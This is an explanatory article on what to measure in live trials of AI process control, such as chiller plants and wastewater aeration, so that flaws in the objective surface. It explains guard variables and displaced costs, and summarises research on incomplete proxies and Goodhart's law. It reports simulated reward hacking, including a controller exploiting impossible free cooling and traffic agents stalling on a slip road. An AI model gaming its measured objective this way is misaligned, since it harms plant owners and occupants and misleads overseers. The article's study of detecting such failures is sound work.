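# What to measure in live trials of AI process control so that flaws in the objective show up

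## What an AI control trial measures and what it can miss

Industrial plants and large buildings run under layers of automatic control. In the bottom layer, local feedback loops hold a temperature, flow or pressure at a target value, the setpoint, by moving a valve or changing a pump's speed. The layer above is supervisory control. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026), a paper on heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC), describes it as the layer that decides setpoints and operating modes every few minutes or hours and leaves the local loops to track them. Supervisory control has traditionally followed fixed rules, but some operators now use machine-learning systems for it, usually to save energy or to get more product from the same input.

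An AI controller of this kind reads the plant's sensors, predicts the results of various setpoints, and sends the most promising ones to the local control loops. These loops stay in place, and so do the safety trips, which are separate devices that stop a machine when a pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit, whatever setpoint the AI has sent. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, advises operators to set thresholds at which the plant falls back to non-AI control, and to keep large language models out of safety decisions.

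Trips and fallbacks are meant to prevent accidents, and they do much less to stop a controller from cutting the energy bill by degrading something nobody measures. A live trial is the natural time to catch this, but only if the people running it have the right instruments in place beforehand.

### What a live trial compares

In a live trial, the AI controller runs the real plant, and engineers compare its results with those of the existing rules, the *baseline controller*, on the same equipment. Many developers first run the controller in "shadow mode". *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre cooling, describes a mode in which the controller computes decisions from live sensor data, but operators only log them. A shadow run can expose odd decisions but not side effects, because the controller's decisions are never applied to the plant.

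Live comparisons are difficult because energy use depends on weather and demand as well as on the controller. For example, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that an AI system running the cooling of several Google data centres went from a 12% improvement in energy used per unit of cooling to around 30% over nine months. The baseline was historical performance before AI control, so anything else that changed over those months could also have affected the figure.

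### The chiller-plant trials

The successor to that project made a fairer comparison and described it in far more detail, so its two plants are the running example here. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

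A chiller plant cools water and pumps it through coils in buildings, where fans blow warm air across the coils and the water absorbs the heat. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, moves that heat into a second pumped loop, the condenser water. This water carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where evaporation releases it to the air. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the compressors and use outside air to cool the water ("free cooling").

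The savings come from balancing trade-offs between these machines. For instance, colder condenser water reduces the chiller's energy use, but the tower fans use more energy to produce it. The best balance shifts with weather, load and the number of machines running. The baseline rules handled this coarsely. At the plant Luo and colleagues illustrate, the rules kept the condenser water setpoint fixed.

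Every five minutes the AI controller took in 50 measurements, which the engineers had picked from 176, and returned values for 12 settings (the trial team loosely calls all of them setpoints). At one of the sites these were:

- seven continuous targets: the outlet temperature of each of three chillers (40 to 52 °F), the cooling tower temperature, the condenser water flow, the pressure difference that drives the chilled water, and the water temperature in free cooling;
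- five counts of machines to run: chillers in normal operation, chillers in free cooling, cooling towers, condenser water pumps and chilled water pumps.

A hand-written rule ended up deciding the number of chillers because that choice has effects over hours, while the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The objective was simple. Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise a numerical reward, and the reward for each five-minute step $t$ was

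$$r_t = -E_t,$$

where $E_t$ is the energy that the chiller plant used in that step. Nothing else entered the reward. Everything else that the building managers cared about had to enter as a limit. An ensemble of ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the limited variables for up to 100,000 combinations of settings. The controller discarded every combination for which a predicted variable, with a margin of one standard deviation of the ten predictions, would cross its limit. From the rest it normally took the one with the lowest predicted energy, after a similar penalty for uncertainty, and one time in twenty it tried a promising setting about which the networks disagreed.

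The local building management system checked each instruction and could change it. If the controller broke a limit by more than the allowed amount, or found no permissible setting, the plant went back to the old rules, and a person at Trane had to flip a switch before AI control could resume.

Each trial lasted three months. The two controllers alternated daily, and the analysis compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI controller used about 9% less energy than the baseline at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use complex. Trane's rules had been tuned before the trials, so the savings are less likely to reflect a weak baseline. The survey describes the trials as two field experiments, not a broad, durable rollout. Evidence from live plants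 remains scarce, and a review of data-centre cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that deployments have lagged well behind the algorithms.

### The vocabulary, on this plant

The *headline metric* is the figure that the engineers both set the controller to improve and use to judge the trial. Here it is the chiller plant's energy use, adjusted for weather and load.

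An *observation constraint* is a limit on a measured plant variable that the controller must meet. In these trials, for example, the water sent to the buildings had an upper limit of 45 °F. The engineers negotiated 24 such constraints with Trane and the building managers. The software can enforce a limit on a setting exactly, but meeting an observation constraint depends on a prediction, and both controllers sometimes violated these constraints.

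A *guard variable* is a quantity outside the headline metric that the trial team measures to see whether the improvement made it worse. Relative humidity in the occupied rooms would be a good one. A guard variable can show changes that a constraint misses. If the baseline delivers water at 42 °F and the AI controller delivers it at 45 °F, and both satisfy the constraint, a pass-or-fail record shows no change, but humidity measurements would show whether the rooms had become damper. Luo and colleagues state that comfort stayed the same, and their evidence is how often each controller kept within the limits, which supports the claim only as far as the limits capture comfort.

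A *measurement gap* is any place, time, quantity or operating range for which the installed measurements do not show what really happens. Examples are a room without a humidity sensor, a thirty-second pressure spike in a plant that records every five minutes, and the bottom of a flow meter's range, where its readings become unreliable.

An *independent channel* is a measurement that does not share the sensor, calibration, model or data path the controller relies on. A freshly calibrated thermometer on the main supply pipe, with its own logger, would qualify. A second sensor wired into the same building management system would be only partly independent, because a fault in the shared data path would corrupt both readings.

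Plant data come from four main kinds of source, and each leaves different gaps. An *online sensor*, such as the temperature probes and flow meters here, reports continuously, but its error can grow unnoticed. A *soft sensor* is a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements. For example, a plant can compute its cooling load from water flow and temperature difference. In American units, the load in tons (one ton is about 3.5 kW) is the flow in gallons per minute times the difference in °F, divided by 24. At 1,200 gallons per minute and a difference of 10 °F, the load is 500 tons, but if one thermometer is off by 1 °F, the formula gives 450 or 550. A *laboratory sample*, such as cooling tower water that a technician tests for minerals and bacteria, can reveal what no probe on the plant detects, but the results come days later and describe only the moment of sampling. The *billing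 meter* belongs to the electricity supplier, so errors in the plant's own data are unlikely to affect it, but it measures the chillers, lifts and lights together.

### Four ways for the headline metric to mislead

The headline metric can improve while the plant as a whole does worse, with the harm appearing in an unmeasured quantity, in another unit or at a later date. Such harm is a *displaced cost*. It can arise because the objective omits a quantity, an instrument measures one wrongly, the accounting boundary is too narrow, or the effect arrives after the trial. It helps to distinguish these causes because their remedies differ.

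Humidity is the obvious candidate for a quantity left out of the objective. Warmer chilled water saves chiller energy, but the building's coils also dry the air, and they need cold water to do it. Trane's own design manual, *Chiller System Design and Control*, warns that raising the water temperature can make the operator lose control of humidity. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives the same warning about adjusting the water temperature too aggressively based on outdoor temperature. A reward that contains only energy favors warmer water no matter how humid the rooms get. The 45 °F limit helps indirectly, but how damp the rooms get at 45 °F depends on the coils and the weather.

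Now suppose that the limit does protect humidity, but the thermometer on the supply pipe reads 2 °F low. Water at 47 °F is then recorded as 45 °F. The records show the limit being met, while the plant saves energy by delivering warmer water than anyone agreed to. In the simulated office plant of Zhao and colleagues, chiller efficiency rises by roughly 3% for each kelvin of warmer water, so an error of this size would save about 3% of chiller energy. Luo and colleagues describe a 2 °F disagreement between two of their own water sensors. This flaw differs from others because the right quantity is on the list and everyone believes it is being monitored. Adding more constraints that rely on the same thermometer would not help.

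If the measurement boundary is too narrow, a trial can record a saving in one place and miss the extra energy used in another. The reward in the chiller trials covered the plant's chillers, towers and pumps, but not the fans that push air across the coils in the buildings. Zhao and colleagues show in simulation how energy use can shift across that boundary. When the plant supplies warmer water, the coil needs more of it, and pump power grows with roughly the cube of the flow. Above about 8 °C the pump reaches full speed, the air leaving the coil gets too warm, and the fan has to move more air, which also takes power that grows with roughly the cube of the flow. Two common rules that warm the water used slightly more energy in total than a fixed setpoint, although a meter on the chiller alone would have recorded a saving in both cases. The differences in total energy, 0.05% and 0.59%, are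 within the modelling error, so the mechanism is more reliable than the figures.

How common the error is in published work emerges from Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those 46 corrected for heat flowing in from the neighbouring rooms. Their worked example is a simulated building in a five-day cold spell, where an advanced controller runs one quarter of the floor area and lets it get cooler. Heating that quarter costs $1.83 less. Heating the rest costs $1.21 more, because warmth leaks through the inner walls, and the true saving is $0.62. When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the overstatement relative to the true saving is

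$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}},$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat conductance between the controlled zone and its neighbour, and $\alpha_{10}$ that between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In the example the ratio is 90 to 45, an overstatement of 200%. For a room with no outside wall, floor or roof, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the entire saving is fictitious.

Fouling is an example of an effect that can appear too late for a trial to measure. Scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers and, according to Luo and colleagues, degrade its performance over months to years. If a controller favours flows and temperatures that speed up fouling, the loss of performance may well come after both the 15 minutes its model predicts and the three months the trial lasts. A longer trial of the same design might not reveal the problem either, because the two controllers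 alternate on the same machines and fouling caused by one raises the energy use of both. There is no evidence that this happened at either site, but the published energy comparison could not have shown it.

### A controller that is simply bad at its job

A flawed objective is a different problem from a controller that performs poorly on its stated objective. Luo and colleagues also encountered the second problem. Their early models often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, without using the settings they were supposed to evaluate. In the training data, the old rules had chosen the same actions so consistently that a model could predict well without learning what any action did. The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model's input and checking whether the prediction moved as experts expected. They fixed it by choosing better inputs and training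 only on data from periods of AI control. If they hadn't, the fault would probably have shown up in the headline metric as a disappointing energy figure.

The simulations of Zhao and colleagues show both kinds of problem. In one case, the electricity tariff included a charge for the highest hourly demand of the week. The learned controller hardly reduced that peak (275 kW, against 279 kW in a plant without storage), while a simple rule brought it down to 209 kW. The charge was part of the objective, but the controller was not good at reducing it. Elsewhere, errors in the plant model allowed physically impossible free cooling, which the learning algorithm quickly found and used. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured objective goes up without the intended one. The energy figures looked excellent, but the errors showed up in two guard variables that the researchers reported for every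 controller, the cooling demand left unserved and the highest supply temperature.

More training might have taught the first controller to cut the peak, but it would only have made the other controller better at exploiting cooling that did not exist.

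## Why optimizing part of what matters can harm the rest

A controller with an incomplete objective may actively reduce the quantities left out, not just neglect them. If an omitted quantity competes with the rewarded ones for the same resource, reducing it raises the reward, so a good optimizer will tend to do so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this idea as a theorem. Its running example is a system that recommends online content, but the model is abstract enough to describe a plant.

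### The incomplete-objective theorem

The model describes the state of the world by $L$ numbers, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, one for each attribute that the owner cares about. For a plant, these might be energy saved, product quality and remaining equipment life. The owner's utility $U(s)$, the true value of the state, rises with every attribute. The attributes share a limited resource, so a state is physically possible only if $C(s) \le 0$. Because $C$ also rises with every attribute, more of one attribute means less of another once the resource is used up. No attribute $s_i$ can fall below its floor $b_i$.

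The designer gives the optimizer an objective, called a proxy, that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. In a live trial, the headline metric is the proxy. The optimizer changes the state gradually, within feasible limits, until the proxy is as high as possible. The objective stays the same throughout.

If this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

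A floor may be tolerable, of course, and the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. The main theorem gives the conditions under which they don't. Take any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider the possible states that are worth at least that much:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}.$$

Suppose that for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then for every incomplete proxy and every attribute it omits, there is a lower limit on that attribute low enough that fully optimizing the proxy leaves utility no higher than $u$. Without compactness, this harm is not guaranteed for at least one proxy.

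The proof extends the argument about floors. The set of states worth at least $u$ is compact, so it contains a state with the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the omitted attribute can be lowered a little from that state and the freed resource spent on a rewarded attribute. This new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must be worth less than $u$. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy therefore has to leave the set.

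Diminishing returns are the usual reason for compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the sensitivity of each attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for the attributes, then the set is compact (given a technical condition that keeps the resource cost from vanishing).

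### Twelve units of effort

Suppose a plant has twelve units of effort to divide among energy saving, product quality and equipment life. The true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so doubling any one of them adds the same value, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only energy saving and product quality.

| Energy, quality, equipment life | Effort used | Proxy | True value |
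|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 12 | 3.01 | 4.11 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 12 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 12 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

The old rules waste three of the twelve units. The AI controller uses them, which raises both the proxy and the true value by 0.81. After that, it can raise the proxy further only by taking units from equipment life. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.47. The plant is worse off than under the old rules once equipment life gets less than about 0.87 units. An engineer who watches only the proxy sees it rise in ever smaller steps, as it also would if a sound controller were converging.

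If a maintenance contract guarantees a floor of one unit for equipment life, the controller stops at 5.5, 5.5 and 1, where the plant is still slightly better off than at the start. Without that floor, equipment life falls towards zero and the true value falls without limit, while the proxy rises slowly towards 3.58.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the optimizer to hold the omitted attributes constant. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the example, this leads to 4.5, 4.5 and 3 units, with a true value of 4.11, close to the best achievable (4.16, with four units each). An observation constraint, such as the 45 °F limit on supply water, is weaker because the controller can still move the temperature all the way to the limit.

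The other remedy is to revise the proxy often, so that it always covers the attributes to which the true value is most sensitive. An optimizer that wastes nothing then improves the true value, provided that it moves only a short way between revisions. When energy and quality are at 4.5 and equipment life is at 3, an extra unit of effort is worth about 0.33 in equipment life and 0.22 in energy or quality, so the objective should be revised at that point to include equipment life. Both remedies require someone to know the state of the omitted attribute.

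### How well a plant fits the theorem

Some of the conditions look realistic. A cooling plant that already runs efficiently faces trade-offs, such as between saving chiller energy and keeping the air dry. Diminishing returns are also plausible, because even if the electricity price is constant, each further kilowatt-hour saved tends to add more humidity or wear than the last. A three-month trial with a fixed reward matches the assumption that nobody revises the objective.

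Real plants violate other conditions of the theorem. Safety trips and equipment limits keep some attributes above a minimum, though humidity in a shopping centre has no trip. Real controllers don't optimize completely either. The one that Luo and colleagues tested chose 12 settings within fixed ranges, using predictions 15 minutes ahead. A plant's losses are also limited, at worst to a ruined machine or a lost customer. The most doubtful assumption is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees something for the rewarded ones, because in some plants the two rise and fall together. The theorem is therefore better evidence of which way an incomplete objective pushes a plant than of how far the plant will move.

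### Misweighting, wrong concepts and narrow scope

Objectives can have flaws other than a missing attribute. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three types.

With *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, a plant might penalize its controller for energy use and for every compressor start, but set the penalty per start below the cost of the wear it causes. The controller will then switch compressors on and off more often than the energy saving justifies.

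An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. For example, an owner who wants a low electricity bill might reward low electricity use per ton of cooling. A chiller that delivers 400 tons of cooling at 0.65 kW per ton draws 260 kW. At 500 tons and 0.60 kW per ton, it draws 300 kW. If the building needs only 400 tons, running the chiller at 500 improves the ratio but raises the bill. Pan and colleagues also classify some outright omissions as ontological, such as a pandemic policy that leaves out political cost.

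A reward has a *scope* misspecification when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. The reward in the chiller trials covered too small an area because it left out the buildings' fans. A reward that covers only the next few hours would miss wear that takes months to appear.

Pan and colleagues tested nine such proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, while varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

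The clearest case is a motorway junction where the AI drives some of the cars. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge from the slip road, which slows the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the networks stop their car on the slip road and never merge. Average speed rises because the many cars on the motorway no longer brake, but the passengers in the stopped car go nowhere. The smaller networks' results would not have predicted this, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such shifts from the agents' behaviour.

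Besides a larger network, finer control and better information also made the optimizer stronger. When the traffic controller could choose its acceleration in finer steps, the proxy stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and it reached a similar proxy score with a slightly lower true reward. In a plant, the equivalent upgrades would be finer setpoint steps and extra sensors. Either upgrade could do harm without changing the headline metric, so a trial team could not assume that good results from the old controller would hold for the new one.

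In most of these cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even under the trained agents that caused the harm. Years of plant data showing that low energy use goes with good quality are therefore weak reassurance, especially since they were collected under the old control rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes more generally that a proxy needs to be validated under the optimization it will guide.

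These experiments used simulations and proxies the researchers picked, and a plant controller usually has far less freedom than their agents had. The experiments show that sudden changes can happen, but not how often they would in a plant.

### When more optimization starts to hurt

The rise and fall in the effort example is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically.

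A policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Its total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy reward and the true reward each define a direction in it. If the angle between these directions is less than 90°, an optimizer that starts in the interior and follows the proxy improves both at first. Eventually it reaches a face and can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. Each new face turns it again, and after each turn the same amount of change in the policy raises the proxy by less.

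In the effort example, the limit of twelve units is the face. At the start, the directions of steepest increase for the proxy and the true value are about 35° apart, so both improve. The proxy gains 0.38 per unit of distance on the way to the limit, then 0.16 and 0.14 on the two steps along it. In a plant, the faces would be limits such as a pump at full speed, a fully open valve or a temperature at its permitted limit.

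This suggests a rule for stopping early. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that harm is impossible, for any true reward within that angle, as long as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{change in policy}} \ge \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward, counting only the part that a change of policy can affect. The optimizer should stop as soon as the ratio falls below the right-hand side. With an accurate proxy, $\theta$ is small and optimization can run almost to the end.

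Tests of the stopping rule used small artificial worlds such as grids and random networks of states. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gave up this much because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle, and the actual one is usually less bad.

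The result gives plant engineers a reason to distrust the last few per cent of a saving, especially when the controller has to change its settings a lot to get them. But they can't apply the rule from the headline metric alone, because they also need $\theta$. If they set $\theta$ too low, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it by occasionally evaluating the true objective, even if each evaluation is costly. In a live trial, the nearest equivalent would be measuring guard variables, so early stopping depends on those measurements and can't replace them.

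### Theory from 2025 and 2026

The theorem, the experiments and the stopping rule all predate 2025. Much of the later theory is about when optimizing part of what matters harms the rest.

A proxy $M$ can be written as the true goal $G$ plus an error, $M = G + \xi$. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the effect of maximizing $M$ on $G$ depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are common enough (a "heavy tail"), the options with the highest $M$ are mostly those with large errors, and further optimization becomes useless or harmful. The impossible free cooling in the simulations of Zhao and colleagues is an error of this sort, since it appeared to save more than any real equipment could.

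That earlier work assumed that the error was unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When both quantities follow a normal distribution, the expected goal among options that score above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ that of the error and $c$ their covariance. With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, about 80% of a very large recorded gain is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that $a$ exceeds $b$, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can turn negative: $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ give $-0.25$, so every recorded unit of gain goes with a quarter-unit of real loss. This is what a large displaced cost looks like in statistical terms. The error varies more than the real benefit does, and it is greatest where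 the true result is worst.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results worsening steadily from useless to harmful as the tail of the error distribution gets heavier. But Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the error depends on the goal and a lighter tail makes the goal collapse faster. The shape of the error distribution is therefore not enough to predict the harm without also knowing how the error relates to the goal.

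In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model of employees who divide their effort among tasks and neglect those that are hard to measure. In the adapted model, the measured reward drives a share $\lambda$ of the agent's behaviour and the true objective drives the rest. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more than the ideal amount of effort into unmeasured dimensions, and typically less. They describe this shortfall as a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug.

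In the effort example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the split is 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4, and the true value is 4.01. This is below the best possible 4.16 but well above the 3.30 of the old rules, which would be the baseline in a trial. A controller can therefore under-invest in equipment life and still leave the plant better off than under the old rules. A plant controller whose only reward is negative energy use corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, a harsher case because only the constraints protect everything else.

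*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a capable enough system with a fixed, outcome-based objective tends towards catastrophe. The proof assumes an enormous space of outcomes whose values are largely unrelated, which poorly describes a plant where the AI adjusts a dozen setpoints within fixed ranges. The paper's "Goldilocks' Law" is more relevant to plants. Under mild conditions, even a proxy that carries very little information about the true reward can improve on the initial policy if a penalty keeps the optimizer close to that policy. In a plant, the natural choice of initial policy is the baseline controller. The law establishes only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, and engineers would still have to find them.

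Adding more terms to the reward can make the outcome worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a process with a long idle state, an intermediate step that lowers the true reward, and a valuable final state. If the proxy reward gives even a little credit for the intermediate step, the best policy under the proxy can be to stay there forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. Defrosting a refrigeration coil is similar because it uses energy and the benefit comes only afterwards. A controller that is rewarded for every minute of defrosting may never go back to cooling.

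*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to three forces: the loss of detail when a rich goal is reduced to a simple score, strong optimization of that score, and mutual adaptation between the system and its evaluator. Mutual adaptation could also arise in a plant if engineers retune the limits using data shaped by the AI controller's behaviour. The paper's explanation remains a hypothesis, and its evidence comes from language and multimodal models.

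### When nothing need get worse

Harm of this kind requires a trade-off, and a badly run plant may still have room to improve what is being optimized without harming anything else. In the effort example, the first improvement comes entirely from slack. Something similar may be true of the chiller plant with the fixed condenser water setpoint, since adjusting the setpoint can save energy without making conditions worse for the people in the building.

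Even without slack, the omitted quantity may improve along with the rewarded ones. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. For instance, running a compressor more steadily could both save energy and reduce wear.

The effort example changes greatly if half of the effort put into saving energy also benefits equipment life. The true values of the four states become about 3.70, 4.67, 4.73 and 4.70, so the true value levels off instead of collapsing. Even a controller that puts no effort directly into equipment life leaves the plant far better off than the old rules did. Wang and Huang also accept that correlation between dimensions reduces the distortion, but they maintain that some remains unless the correlation is perfect.

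Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as the networks grew. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the score went up too. But whether a proxy did harm depended on how the researchers made the agent stronger. Their summary lists another Atari proxy, which penalized jerky movement too lightly, as harmless, yet when they trained for longer on a proxy of this kind, the true reward rose and then fell. In the artificial worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, about four in five cases showed no drop in the true reward. Neither figure is an estimate for real plants, because their objectives and trade-offs are not drawn at random.

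An engineer cannot tell from the headline metric which kind of plant this is. In both versions of the effort example, the proxy rises from 2.20 to 3.01, 3.41 and 3.55, so the engineer has to measure equipment life to distinguish the plateau from the collapse.

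## What live trials found when they measured more than the headline

Wastewater treatment is a good place to look for harm that an energy meter cannot measure. Treatment plants blow air through tanks to help bacteria break down pollution, and this aeration typically uses more than half of a plant's electricity. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, explain that too little air risks breaking the discharge limits, while too much mainly wastes electricity. Operators therefore aerate more than they need to, and an AI controller can save electricity by predicting the load and cutting the excess air.

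Discharge limits apply to the water leaving a plant, but aeration also affects the plant's gas emissions, above all nitrous oxide (N₂O), which warms the climate about 275 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Isle Utilities, a consultancy that helps utilities adopt new technology, reports in *Cutting Wastewater GHGs* that N₂O makes up as much as 80% of greenhouse gas emissions at some plants, and that most plants have relied on generic emission factors. These factors estimate N₂O as a fixed percentage of incoming nitrogen, so the estimate stays the same however the blowers run and cannot show whether an aeration controller on trial has changed N₂O emissions.

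### Why less air can raise or lower nitrous oxide

Nitrogen arrives mostly as ammonium, and bacteria remove it in two stages. With air, they oxidise the ammonium to nitrate (nitrification). Without air, other bacteria turn the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas (denitrification). In simplified form:

$$\text{NH}_4^+ \rightarrow \text{NH}_2\text{OH} \rightarrow \text{NO}_2^- \rightarrow \text{NO}_3^-$$

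$$\text{NO}_3^- \rightarrow \text{NO}_2^- \rightarrow \text{NO} \rightarrow \text{N}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{N}_2$$

Nitrous oxide is a normal intermediate of the second stage. It stays dissolved until the bacteria break it down or air bubbles carry it out of the water, so restarting the blowers too early can release a burst of it. The first stage can also produce the gas. Purecontrol, a French company that sells AI aeration control, explains in *Reducing N2O emissions in WWTPs* (2026) that nitrifying bacteria release it under stress, such as a drop in oxygen or a sudden surge of pollution. It can also form when oxygen is plentiful, as a by-product when bacteria oxidise hydroxylamine (NH₂OH), so reducing the air supply suppresses this source but may increase the release caused by low oxygen.

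In one full-scale plant, the headline metric and the guard variable improved together. Duan, van den Akker and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating nitrous oxide emissions at a full-scale wastewater treatment plant*, lowered the dissolved oxygen in a plant that treats its water in batches. The emission factor fell from 0.89% to 0.58%, a reduction of 2.35 tonnes of nitrous oxide a year, and aeration energy fell by 20%. Long-term monitoring found no loss of nutrient removal. Duan and colleagues attribute the drop in emissions mainly to the hydroxylamine route.

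Filali, Fayolle and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of aeration control on N2O emission*, compared two identical tanks that received the same wastewater. One ran a new strategy that favoured both stages at once, and the other kept separate aerated and unaerated phases. Each emitted about 0.004% of the incoming nitrogen as nitrous oxide, but the emissions followed different patterns over time, apparently because high air flows affect how the gas moves between water and air. A few spot measurements could therefore have made either tank look better. The result is also weak evidence about plants that emit more, since the emission factor that Duan and colleagues started from was over two hundred times as high.

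*The trade-off between N2O emission and energy saving through aeration control* (Abulimiti, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found a conflict between the two, though only in simulation. The researchers calibrated a model of a full-scale plant with a year of hourly water data and compared very low oxygen (0.2 to 1 mg per litre) with low oxygen (1 to 2 mg per litre). With today's electricity supply, the very low setting gave the lowest total emissions. With the cleaner supply they expect by 2050, it gave 3.6 to 4.2% more than the other setting, because the electricity it saved no longer made up for the extra N2O.

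The starting point matters, then. A plant that aerates far too much can probably cut back and reduce both electricity and nitrous oxide, while one that already runs short of oxygen may be pushed into the stress that produces the gas. The timing of the air matters as well, because it decides how much dissolved gas escapes before bacteria can consume it. And whether the climate gains overall depends on the electricity grid. If a controller saves $S$ kilowatt-hours on a grid that emits $g$ kg of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and nitrous oxide rises by $\Delta N$ kg, the net change in emissions is

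$$275\,\Delta N - gS.$$

Extra nitrous oxide emissions cancel the climate benefit of saving electricity when $\Delta N = gS/275$, where $\Delta N$ is the extra nitrous oxide in kilograms, $S$ is the electricity saved in kilowatt-hours, and $g$ is the grid's emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Abitbol and colleagues use a world average of about 0.5 for $g$, so 1.8 grams of nitrous oxide cancel each kilowatt-hour saved. For France, the savings in their data correspond to a $g$ of about 0.038, so 0.14 grams are enough.

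A controller's objective can also include nitrous oxide. *Smart Wastewater Treatment Aeration for Reducing Operational Costs and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2021) describes a small Danish plant where the developers wrote four alternative objectives for the same controller: nutrient levels in the outflow, electricity, operating cost, and greenhouse gases including nitrous oxide. Someone still has to choose among them, and the greenhouse gas objective requires a reliable figure for nitrous oxide.

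### A large study that checked the water

Abitbol and colleagues studied 164 French plants run by the water company Veolia, using data from January 2022 to July 2025. Of these plants, 139 switched their aeration at various dates to Purecontrol's AI system, which minimises electricity cost subject to limits on water quality. The researchers compared the change at each plant that switched with the change at plants that had not yet done so.

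With the AI in control full time, electricity use fell by 5.4% on average over the first ten weeks (95% confidence interval about 2 to 9%). Electricity costs fell by 8.2%, because most of the reduction came in expensive hours. In practice, the AI was off 42% of the time after installation, and installing it reduced electricity use by 3.0%.

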